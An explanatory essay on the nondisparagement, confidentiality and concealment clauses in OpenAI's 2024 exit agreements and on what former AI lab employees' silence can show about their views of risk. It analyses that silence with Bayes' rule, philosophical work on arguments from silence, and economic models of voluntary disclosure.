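# What the silence of AI lab employees shows about their views of risk

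## The agreements and how they became public in 2024

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs describe the technology as potentially dangerous, and their current and former employees are best placed to judge the danger. Outsiders therefore listen closely to what lab staff say in public, and also draw conclusions from what they don't say. They reason that if hardly anyone who has worked at a lab criticises it, insiders probably see little to worry about. This is an argument from silence, an inference about whether something is true from the fact that a source did not say it.

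In 2024 outsiders learned that some of the silence was contractual. In May it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. In July Anthropic acknowledged nondisparagement terms in some of its own agreements. The wording matters here because different terms bar people from discussing different things, and some bind only people who have already left.

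### The resignations of May 2024

In mid-May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who was also a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a friendly message about his confidence in the company. Jan Leike wrote only "I resigned." Other members of the safety and policy teams had left in the months before, and outsiders had heard little about why. William Saunders, who had left the superalignment team in February, said "no comment" when someone asked him.

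Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, reported the public's theories about the departures in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024). People asked whether the company had forced the two men out, or whether they were protesting against some secret and dangerous project. Others wondered if this was delayed fallout from November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Some commentators took Leike's two words as a coded alarm. Others found them reassuring, because they thought a man who expected imminent catastrophe would have broken any agreement to say so.

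On Friday 17 May, Leike explained his resignation, writing that he worried OpenAI had moved away from a safety-focused culture. The same day, Piper reported that many others had kept quiet because they had signed a contract.

### What departing staff signed

Vox later reproduced several versions of the exit papers. The set that OpenAI (2024) was using that year consists of a letter confirming the resignation and a contract titled General Release. A general release is ordinarily a waiver in which the signer gives up the right to sue over past events. Much of the document does this, but clauses 10 to 14 go a good deal further.

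Clause 14 caused most of the outcry. It is a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise a company, which can cover criticism based only on public information. The employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protects OpenAI's officers, directors and investors, among others.

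The scope of the clause is debatable. One signer, who later worked at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The signer had assumed at the time that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had since heard from lawyers that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. A departing employee with a week to decide could not be sure that either was true.

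Clause 12 keeps in force the confidentiality agreement that OpenAI's staff had signed on joining. A confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement, is a promise not to reveal non-public information learned at work. The definition of protected information covers trade secrets and computer programs, but also staffing, practices, and "contract provisions and philosophies". It would include almost any first-hand account of how the company had handled a safety question.

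Clause 10 requires the employee to keep the terms of the agreement completely confidential "now and forever." Terms of this type may be called concealment clauses. They forbid the signer to reveal the agreement or its contents, including any nondisparagement clause. Under clause 10, the signer may tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, parents and children, but is liable if any of them passes the information on. Read literally, the clause covers the terms and the money, but Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence counted as a violation.

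Exceptions allow a signer to give information to state and federal agencies, comply with a court order, disclose sexual harassment, and exercise rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects workers who act together over their working conditions. None of these exceptions plainly covers a former researcher who wants to tell a newspaper or the public that the company is careless about the risks of its technology.

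Under Clause 11, anyone who breaks the promises above is liable for all damages OpenAI might incur and, if OpenAI proves the breach, for its reasonable legal fees. OpenAI may also take back whatever it gave the employee under the agreement, including equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* opens by pointing out that this liability had no upper limit and could ruin a person. Most disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might never have heard of one.

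### Equity, deadlines and the right to sell

In return, clause 1 let the employee keep vested equity, a stake in the company that the employee had already earned. OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, and for many it was worth millions of dollars. Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but it is uncommon to make people sign one to keep pay they have already earned. Vox asked four specialists in employment law whether such a bargain was normal, and one of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

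The legal basis for the threat was in a separate document, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the holding company through which staff held their equity. Section 7.5(c) gives a departing member 60 days to deliver a general release of claims "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". If the member fails to do so, the company cancels the member's units, and the member must return any payments earned on them since the departure.

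The holding company's rules allowed departing employees 60 days to sign the General Release, but under clause 24 the release became void unless they signed within seven. When one departing employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative replied by email that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox reported that most people signed.

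After one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers. It had replaced the threat to cancel his units with a warning that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This was a serious threat because OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. Section 7.9 of the holding company agreement lets the manager, an OpenAI company, decide who may sell, how much and at what price, and section 7.2 bars any other transfer without the company's consent. Somebody shut out of every tender offer would still own the units but could not sell them without that consent.

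Other sections let OpenAI remove a member if it judged, in good faith, that their continued membership was materially adverse to its interests, and then cancel that member's units. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time at the agreement's "fair market value." Nothing in the reporting shows that OpenAI used these powers against a critic. Former employees told Vox that the powers still made them nervous, because a promise not to use one left the others in place.

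### Why current employees did not know

Section 7.5(c) refers to a release of claims, a standard business document, but does not mention nondisparagement or secrecy. A careful new recruit could have read it without learning that the release would restrict criticism. The resignation letter is no more informative. It mentions the release that the departing employee must sign and adds that "such agreement will be provided to you." Staff saw the full text only when they were leaving, and once they had signed, clause 10 prevented them from warning their former colleagues.

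This explains why Piper's first article caused what Vox called a firestorm inside OpenAI. Current employees had not signed the General Release, and most did not know what was in it, so clause 14 was not what kept them quiet before May 2024. They did have their confidentiality agreements and their jobs to consider.

### What each kind of term blocks

People often call all of these promises "NDAs," and "gag clause" is a general name for any contract term that limits what a person may say about an employer. The differences between the promises matter when interpreting an employee's silence.

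Suppose a former employee knows from internal meetings that managers cut short the safety tests on a new model. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing this, with or without a nondisparagement clause. If the company instead publishes its testing schedule and the former employee thinks it reckless, a confidentiality agreement allows them to say so, but a nondisparagement clause forbids it. The clause therefore keeps outsiders from hearing an expert's opinion of public facts, which is often what they most want from a former insider.

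The signer who went to METR made the same distinction, and thought confidentiality was one of the biggest obstacles to criticizing the labs over safety. This person said that fear of losing money had never affected their decisions, and that the labs' informal powers, such as making life harder for a critic's colleagues, and researchers' wish to stay neutral mattered more. By contrast, in a post on 24 May 2024 that Fortune (2024) reproduced, Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, reported signing "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity." The two accounts are compatible, since the first concerns the decision to speak and the second the decision to sign, but they suggest that the contract does not explain all of the silence.

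If outsiders know that a group of people are barred from criticising a company, they can discount the group's silence. A concealment clause keeps outsiders from knowing, so a person under contract looks the same to them as a person with no complaint. The clause can also outlast the promise it hides. A comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says that one early employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, later received an email that lifted only the nondisparagement term and the nonsolicitation term (a promise not to lure away a company's staff or customers). The employee wanted to announce this, but noticed that doing so would reveal a clause that was still secret, and wrote to the company for permission first.

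### From the refusal to the release

The secrecy depended on everyone signing the General Release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 without signing it. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his explanation on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people). TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company later. The confidentiality agreement from his first day still bound him, but the General Release's concealment clause did not, so he could say publicly what refusing to sign had cost him.

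Piper's first report followed on 17 May. OpenAI did not comment in time for publication, but a spokesperson then sent Piper a statement: "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity". The spokesperson added that the company would not do so if people left without signing. Piper's sources regarded this as a change of policy. When asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

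The company's claim that it never cancelled anyone's equity may well be true, and no evidence of a cancellation has surfaced. But we would also expect no cancellations if the threat had worked, since a company has no reason to cancel the equity of people who sign.

Altman apologised on 18 May. There had been a provision about "potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents, Altman wrote, and it should never have been there: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. (The nondisparagement terms themselves were older. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces them to at least 2017, when OpenAI was still only a non-profit and had no equity to threaten anyone with.)

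Piper's second article appeared on 22 May, with documents that made these apologies harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company agreement on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a resignation letter containing the 60-day condition in plain language, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the General Release. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

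A busy executive may sign a document without reading every page, though the resignation letter is short. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a court declaration in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his accusation that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Whether he is right makes little difference to what the silence means, because departing staff received the same papers whatever Altman knew.

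Also on 22 May, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and freeing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions at a staff meeting that day. On 23 May the company confirmed the change and, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), said it covered most former employees. OpenAI sent former employees individual memos; Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* carried CNBC's account of the memo. People who refer to OpenAI's "release" of its former staff mean this notice, not the General Release that staff had signed on leaving.

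The notice did not free people with mutual agreements, under which the company had also promised not to disparage them. In some of the emails, OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while the General Release can be changed only in a writing that both parties sign. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change, but OpenAI had not promised to include its critics in future tender offers.

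## When silence counts as evidence

If an outsider heard no criticism from a former OpenAI employee in early 2024, the employee might have had no serious complaint, or might have had one and kept it private. The silence is evidence that the employee had no serious complaint only if people without one are more likely to stay silent than people with one. Gag clauses weaken that evidence because they make people with serious complaints less likely to speak publicly.

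### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

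The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 makes the hypothesis more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) apply this rule to missing evidence in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*. They illustrate a ratio of 1 with Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Astronomers would fail to see the teapot whether or not it was there, so their failure is no evidence either way.

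With lab staff, the hypothesis is that a particular person has a grave concern about the company, and the observation is that this person has not criticised it in public. The rate of speaking is the probability that a person who holds a given view states it in public. The ratio for silence is therefore:

(1 − chance of speaking if concerned) ÷ (1 − chance of speaking if not concerned)

People with a grave concern criticise their employers more often than people without one, so an employee's silence is evidence that they don't have such a concern. It is strong evidence only if concerned people usually speak.

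### Absence of evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in a 2009 article that the slogan "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which seems to rule out any argument from silence, cannot be literally true. *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply by Strevens (2008), sets out the reasoning with Sober's example of a fossil hunt. To learn whether two species share an ancestor, scientists look for the fossil of a creature midway between them. Finding one would make a shared ancestor more probable, so finding none makes it less probable, because the chances of finding and not finding a fossil must add up to one. By the same reasoning, anyone who would treat a former employee's public warning as evidence of trouble has to treat the lack of a warning as at least some evidence against it.

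Sober thought the slogan's defenders must really mean that finding nothing is usually very weak evidence. Few animals leave fossils, and expeditions miss most of the fossils that exist, so an expedition will probably find nothing whether or not the species share an ancestor.

Strevens accepts the arithmetic but takes the slogan to mean that absence, though evidence, is typically not objective evidence, because informed people cannot agree on how strong it is. The chance of missing a fossil depends on where the creature lived, what ate it and how its bones came to rest, and scientists disagree about all of these. They will agree that failing to find a fossil counts against the creature's existence, but not on how much. For Strevens, agreement on the direction alone is worthless, since it leaves open whether the creature never existed or nobody has looked hard enough. Finding a fossil causes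 no such dispute, because it shows that the creature existed.

Strevens also excludes cases in which the search never happened. If the expedition has not come back, or its truck broke down on the way, the lack of fossils is not evidence. Likewise, if an employee would never break a nondisparagement clause, whatever they thought of the company, their silence is no evidence of their views.

Absence can still be strong evidence when people have searched well. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, points out that archaeologists routinely conclude that a site was empty in some period because they found nothing from it, and that other archaeologists accept this. Human settlements leave a lot of durable rubbish, and a careful dig will probably find some of it. Wallach measures the strength of the inference with the formula (1 − αq)/(1 − α), where α is the chance of detecting a trace if one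 exists and q is the chance that a stray trace lies at a site where nobody lived. This is the probability of finding nothing at an empty site divided by the probability of finding nothing at an inhabited one, so higher numbers mean stronger evidence of absence. With q at 0.1, finding nothing gives a ratio of 1.1 for a fossil hunt with a detection chance of 0.1, about 1.2 for a surface survey with a chance of perhaps 0.2, and nearly 5 for an excavation with a chance of 0.8.

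Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, disputes the view that absence should count only where people had good reason to expect evidence. Brewer argues that scientists who study the deep past rely on absences even though they seldom expect to find much, and proposes a more pragmatic test. Even if Brewer is right about when researchers may rely on a weak absence, it is still weak evidence.

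### Where arguments from silence usually fail

Historians argue from silence when a writer who should have mentioned an event did not, and they conclude that it never happened. In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew traced the difficulty with such arguments to the probability that the source would have mentioned the event if it had happened. When that probability is close to 1, there is "no limit" on the strength of the argument, according to McGrew as quoted by Wallach. For historical texts the probability is usually low, because an event can go unmentioned for many reasons.

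McGrew roughly estimates the probability that an event would be mentioned by multiplying three probabilities: that the writer would have noticed the event, that the writer would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived for historians to read. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), gives an example in which a historian initially thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. If each step has a probability of 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each step has a probability of 0.67, silence raises it to less than 0.6.

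The argument is even weaker when one source reports on another. Milstead's main example is the argument by Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic, that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's writings are lost, so Cassels relied on the historian Eusebius, who described them two centuries later and did not mention Papias using those Gospels. The argument now requires six steps to hold, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If each has a probability of 0.6, the silence is almost no evidence. Most people are in a similar position with AI labs. They do not follow what former employees post on specialist forums, and they infer that staff are untroubled because they have not read otherwise in a newspaper.

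### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who studies how people depend on each other for knowledge, has asked when it is safe to think "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions. The person must rely on some source, and that source must be reliable at finding out and passing on news of the relevant kind. Enough time must have passed for the news to arrive. The source must have been silent, and the person must be able to receive a report if there is one.

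Lab employees are well placed to learn what happens inside their companies, but gag clauses mean outsiders can't rely on them to report it. OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise the company, yet nobody mentioned this in public for about seven years, until May 2024, because the people who knew had also promised not to reveal the terms. During that time, an outsider could have wrongly inferred from the silence that no leading lab required such a promise.

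An outsider who made this mistake would have had trouble detecting it. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, stresses that for Goldberg the sources' actual reliability matters. A person can be wrongly convinced that they would have heard, and notice no difference. Levy also thinks the inference can survive some censorship. If social media sites remove a bad objection to climate science, the public can still trust the scientists, provided the scientists have considered and rejected it. This defence helps little with gag clauses, which restrict the experts themselves.

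### From noticing a problem to being heard

McGrew's questions need some adapting for employees. Suppose a lab has a serious safety problem. For the public to learn of it from a particular employee, that employee has to notice the problem, judge it serious and be willing to speak, and what they say has to reach the public.

Someone who works on another project may never notice a problem. Two researchers who both see managers shorten a test may disagree about whether it matters. A person's willingness to speak out depends on their contract, but also on money, career plans and loyalty to former colleagues. Whether anyone hears them depends on journalists and their readers. Levy observes that the media do not report every change in expert opinion, since many are too small or obscure. A technical complaint about a lab's testing methods could easily go unreported for the same reason.

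If the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is about 0.17. The public would hear from this employee only about one time in six, even though each step is at least as likely as not.

The calculation changes if the question is whether the employee has a grave concern, rather than whether the company has a serious problem. An employee with a grave concern has already noticed something and judged it serious, so only the last two steps remain, and the rate of speaking is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Silence is therefore better evidence about what the employee thinks than about what the company is doing.

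### One employee, free and bound

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An outsider starts with a probability of 0.30 that a particular former employee has a grave concern about the company. If free to criticise the company, the former employee speaks out with probability 0.40 when they have such a concern and 0.02 when they don't. The second probability isn't zero because people sometimes go public over smaller grievances. A nondisparagement clause makes both probabilities of speaking out ten times smaller.

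| | Free to criticise | Bound by a nondisparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of speaking if concerned | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Chance of speaking if not concerned | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.60/0.98 = 0.61 | 0.96/0.998 = 0.96 |
| Probability of grave concern after silence | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Probability of grave concern after public criticism | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the free employee, multiplying the starting odds of 0.43 by 0.61 gives odds of 0.26, or a probability of about 0.21, so the outsider has learned something, but not much. For the bound employee, the odds hardly change, and the probability falls only to about 0.29. On Wallach's scale, the free employee's silence scores about 1.6, slightly above a walking survey of an archaeological site and far below an excavation. The bound employee's silence scores 1.04, below the fossil hunt.

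In the bottom row, criticism is 20 times as likely from a concerned person as from an unconcerned one in both columns, because the clause divides both rates by ten and the tens cancel out. They do not cancel for silence, because the outsider has to subtract each rate from one before dividing. Strevens finds the same pattern with fossils. When an expedition finds a fossil, doubts about how often bones survive and how often diggers find them mostly drop out of the calculation, but they stay in it when the expedition finds nothing.

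Strevens's complaint about objectivity also applies to an employee who is free to speak. An outsider who starts with a probability of 0.30 that the employee is worried, and who thinks worried people speak out 80% of the time, would lower it to 0.08 on hearing nothing. Another who starts at 0.30 but thinks they speak out 10% of the time would lower it only to 0.28. The two outsiders disagree only about how often worried employees speak out, and they can't settle that from the silence itself.

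A clause also may not deter everyone equally. Someone with a grave concern might accept a lawsuit or the loss of their equity, while someone with a minor grievance would not. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked his equity when he refused to sign. If bound employees with a grave concern spoke with probability 0.20 instead of 0.04, their silence would lower the probability of a grave concern from 0.30 to about 0.26. That is a larger drop than in the table, but still smaller than for a free employee. The argument that "they would have broken the contract if it were really bad" depends on how likely such employees are to speak, and people who make it rarely give an estimate.

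### Why a clause does not make silence ominous

People who learn that a company has gagged its former staff may mistakenly read their silence as a bad sign. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses an error of this type. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren testified in favour of action against Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had not committed any sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. Yudkowsky answers that saboteurs might wait, but a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs, so it should have made Warren at least slightly less suspicious.

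A clause that binds everyone alike also lowers the rate of speaking for people with and without a grave concern, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 but not past it. If the clause silenced everyone, the ratio would be 1 and the outsider's estimate would stay at 0.30. An outsider who had lowered their estimate to 0.21 because of the silence should raise it back to 0.29 after learning of the clause. That increase corrects the earlier inference, so it gives no reason to go above 0.30.

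Silence is a sign of concern only if concerned employees criticise the company less often than other employees do. A company could try to bring this about by gagging only its likely critics, but the effect would be tiny. Suppose an outsider thinks an employee has a 0.30 probability of being concerned. If concerned employees spoke with probability 0.01 and others with probability 0.02, the employee's silence would raise that estimate to about 0.302, because nearly everyone is silent anyway. The outsider would learn far more from finding out who had received the gagging contract. OpenAI gave its exit papers to departing staff as standard, so a signature reveals little about the signer's opinions.

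Outsiders also need to discount what they do hear from employees, because nondisparagement clauses restrict criticism but not praise. Joshi, in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022), compares this kind of situation to drawing marbles from a jar. Someone shakes a jar of 100 red and blue marbles, takes ten from the top and gets eight blue and two red. They can be fairly confident that most of the marbles are blue, until they learn that the red ones are heavier and tend to sink. Joshi concludes that they should then become much less confident, and might even suspect that most are red, since two red marbles reached the top despite their weight. In the same way, the few people who criticise a lab despite a contract are evidence of concern, but the silence of the others is not.

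Refusing to answer a direct question is different from never having criticised the company. Young and colleagues asked 325 people in Britain to read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. The readers took this as a sign that the reforms had failed, since a member of the government would have wanted to say they had succeeded. They drew this conclusion more strongly when the politician was the finance minister, who would know the answer, and when the question came up in Parliament, where lying was illegal. Similarly, a contented former employee bound by a nondisparagement clause is still free to say that the company is careful. If someone asks and the employee says "no comment", as William Saunders did, the answer may be mild evidence of concern. The employee may also have a habit of never discussing former employers, or may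 have chosen silence for its effect on the audience. Simple rates of speaking do not capture that last motive.

### Risk views, criticism and hidden facts

Observers of AI labs tend to conflate three meanings of "concern". An employee may believe that AI is dangerous, disapprove of how their employer behaves, or know a damaging fact that the public does not. A person can have any one of these concerns without the others, and gag clauses affect each differently.

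An employee who publicly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is expressing a view about the technology, not criticising a company, so in most cases OpenAI's clause would not have applied. There are borderline cases, such as when the employee adds that the company is building the technology anyway. In general, though, employees should be about as likely to say that AI is dangerous with or without the clause. If a former employee often writes about AI but has never expressed alarm about it, outsiders cannot attribute this to the contract, and the "free" column of the table is the better guide.

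A high estimate of AI risk is also poor evidence about the employer. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may work at a lab because they consider it more careful than its competitors. An outsider who hears many high estimates from a lab's staff and no complaints about the lab might conclude that the staff fear the technology and trust the company. If the staff are under nondisparagement clauses, only the conclusion about fear has much support, because the clauses discourage them from criticizing the company.

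Nondisparagement clauses target criticism of the employer, so the "bound" column applies here. The clauses also affect how outsiders should take a company's claims about itself. *Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) explains Goldberg's later argument that when someone makes an assertion in a conversation and a listener visibly says nothing, others may assume by default that the listener does not reject it. The assumption fails if the listener has a reason for staying silent, such as oppression. People reason about press statements in a similar way, though a press statement is not quite a conversation. When a chief executive says that safety comes first and no former employee objects, the public tends to count this as agreement. If a contract forbids former employees to object, the public has no grounds for that inference.

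Confidentiality agreements cover hidden facts, so lifting a nondisparagement clause does little to make silence about those facts more informative. A danger may also exist without anyone being gravely concerned about it, and no estimate of how often a single person would speak up can solve that problem. Joshi imagines three engineers who look after a dam that local officials badly want to succeed. All three know that the materials are right and the structure is sound. Each also knows one worrying thing that the others do not: the rainfall has been unusually high, the spillway has defects, or the outlet pipe needs better maintenance. If all the facts have equal weight, each engineer has two reasons for confidence and one for worry, and honestly concludes that the dam will hold. Together they have three reasons for worry and two for confidence, but social pressure stops them from sharing what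 they know. Former employees from three teams at a lab could be in the same position if their confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing what they know in public.

Jan Leike announced his resignation from OpenAI in two words, and some commentators were reassured because he raised no alarm. His silence was reasonable evidence against the idea that he knew OpenAI was about to cause a disaster, but very weak evidence against his having serious criticisms of the company, which he published soon afterwards.

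## How people read withheld information: theory and laboratory experiments

People often decide whether to speak by considering how others will interpret their silence, and a careful audience tries to allow for that. Economists call this problem voluntary disclosure, and usually illustrate it with managers who hold financial news and investors who have to guess at it. The reasoning also applies to a company that can keep its former staff quiet, and to a former employee deciding whether to criticise it.

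### Why silence can look like the worst news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that under certain conditions nobody can hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose a company knows how good its safety work is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. The company wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible. It can stay silent but cannot lie. It can also prove its quality at no cost, and outsiders know that it can.

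If outsiders gave every silent company the average rating of 0.5, all companies better than 0.5 would publish their proof. Outsiders would notice that only companies below 0.5 were still silent and would cut the rating to 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would then publish too, and the rating would fall to 0.125. Economists call this process unraveling, and it stops only when every company but the worst has disclosed. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two standard reasons why it may stop earlier: disclosure may cost something, or the audience may be unable to tell whether a silent person has any information.

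The conclusion reverses when the person with the information wants the audience to think worse of the company. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) allows for speakers who want to raise the audience's opinion and speakers who want to lower it. A former employee who wanted to expose a careless company would speak whenever their evidence was worse than outsiders assumed, so outsiders could take the employee's silence to mean that there was nothing bad to report. People who find the silence of lab staff reassuring rely on this version of the argument. It works only if the employee loses nothing by speaking and can prove what they say, and outsiders know that the employee could have spoken.

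OpenAI's terms for departing staff undermined all of these conditions. The nondisparagement clause made criticism expensive, because a signer who broke it risked losing their equity and being sued for damages. Under the confidentiality agreement, a former employee might say that managers had rushed a safety test, but could not publish the emails that showed it. The concealment clause kept the public from learning that former staff had given up the right to criticise the company, so outsiders assumed they still had it.

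### When the audience does not know who could have spoken

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the economist Ronald Dye worked out what happens when only the last condition fails. He asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the business itself. In his model, investors cannot be sure that a manager has any news. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern in several later models. A former employee with no complaints is in a similar position to the manager who knows nothing, since nobody can prove that they have nothing to say.

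Dye's case is easy to work through with the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose that with probability p a company has an honest account of its safety work, written by former staff, which it can publish or block. Otherwise no such account exists, perhaps because nobody cared to write one. Call the rating that outsiders give a silent company v. A company that has an account publishes it if its quality is above v, which leaves two groups of silent companies. Those with no account make up a share 1 − p of all companies and have an average quality of 0.5. Those blocking an account make up a share pv and have an average quality of v/2. The rating has to equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

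v = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + pv × v/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pv]

Solving for v gives:

v = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

The same formula applies to a potential critic who knows how serious a company's problems are. Outsiders believe the critic is free to speak with probability p. Here v is the seriousness they infer from the critic's silence, so the company's rating is 1 − v.

| Probability p | Rating when the company may be blocking a report | Rating when a critic may be free to speak |
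|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

When p is 0.5, silence lowers the company's rating only from 0.5 to 0.41, so a company whose true quality is 0.2 benefits from staying silent. If outsiders learned that former staff had plenty to say and that the company was stopping them, p would rise towards 1 and outsiders would assume something close to the worst. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reports a related result: the more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the less the firm withholds.

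In the last column, the company benefits from a different mistake. Outsiders who think a critic is free to speak with probability 0.9 rate the company 0.76 when they hear nothing. If the critic is under a contract they would never break, the silence is uninformative and the rating should have stayed at 0.5. A hidden clause thus protects a company in both situations. It keeps outsiders from suspecting that the company is blocking bad reports, and it lets them mistake gagged employees for satisfied ones.

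### What speaking costs

Most people face some obstacle to speaking, but not one that makes it impossible. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat every obstacle as a cost that the speaker knows and the audience can only guess. Dye's model is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite. An employee who signed nothing is close to the zero-cost case, and one who would never break a contract is close to the infinite-cost case.

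If every critic has the same amount to lose by speaking, and the audience knows how much, silence rules out the worst problems. Suppose a critic will speak only if this raises outsiders' estimate of the company's problems by at least 0.3. The critic then speaks when the problems are worse than 0.6. Outsiders who hear nothing conclude that the problems lie between 0 and 0.6 and settle on 0.3, so a critic who knows the problems are at exactly 0.6 would raise the estimate by just enough to make speaking worthwhile. If the required increase were above 0.5, nobody would speak.

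The commentators who were reassured by Jan Leike's two-word resignation reasoned this way, but they did not know what he would lose by speaking. Potential losses varied from person to person. Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose most of his family's wealth, while the signer who went to METR said that fear of losing money had never affected their decisions. Without knowing what a person would lose by speaking, outsiders cannot tell which problems that person's silence rules out.

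Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to a sample of earnings forecasts by company managers and estimated that such costs are high on average and vary widely. Many of the managers also volunteered bad news, which the older models rule out. People evidently do not follow the sharp cut-off in Dye's model, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Why more potential critics may not help

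OpenAI had many former employees, but this doesn't necessarily mean that at least one of them would have spoken up if something were badly wrong. In a model by Kartik and colleagues, several people hold separate pieces of evidence, and each decides whether to reveal it. When people lose something by disclosing, each is less likely to speak if the others are likely to.

The reason is that when a critic stays silent, the audience thinks better of the company than the critic believes it should. If somebody else may also speak, the critic expects that person's evidence to move the audience part of the way towards the truth anyway, so the critic would achieve less by accepting the personal harm of speaking. The effect appears even when the two speakers want the audience to reach opposite conclusions, so it is not ordinary free-riding. In some of the paper's examples, adding a second potential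 speaker leaves the audience worse off.

The effect reverses if people suffer more from staying silent than from speaking, and each potential speaker then makes the others more willing to talk. A former employee may feel guilty about keeping quiet, or fear that the facts will come out later and that others will ask why they hid them. But a gag clause gives them more to lose by speaking. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee with millions of dollars of equity at stake and no legal duty to inform the public probably had more to lose by speaking than by staying silent.

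### When someone ignores a question

These models describe what a perfectly careful audience would infer. Young and colleagues studied how ordinary people interpret silence, using British volunteers who read about a politician ignoring a question on tax reform. The researchers set out the reasoning as a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. In the network, a speaker's expertise determines whether they have a belief at all. What they say depends on that belief, on what they want the audience to think and how strongly they want it, and on how important accuracy is to them. Speakers state their belief if it suits them. If it does not, they lie when accuracy matters little to them and say nothing when it matters a lot. Silence therefore suggests that the speaker wanted to give an answer they did not believe.

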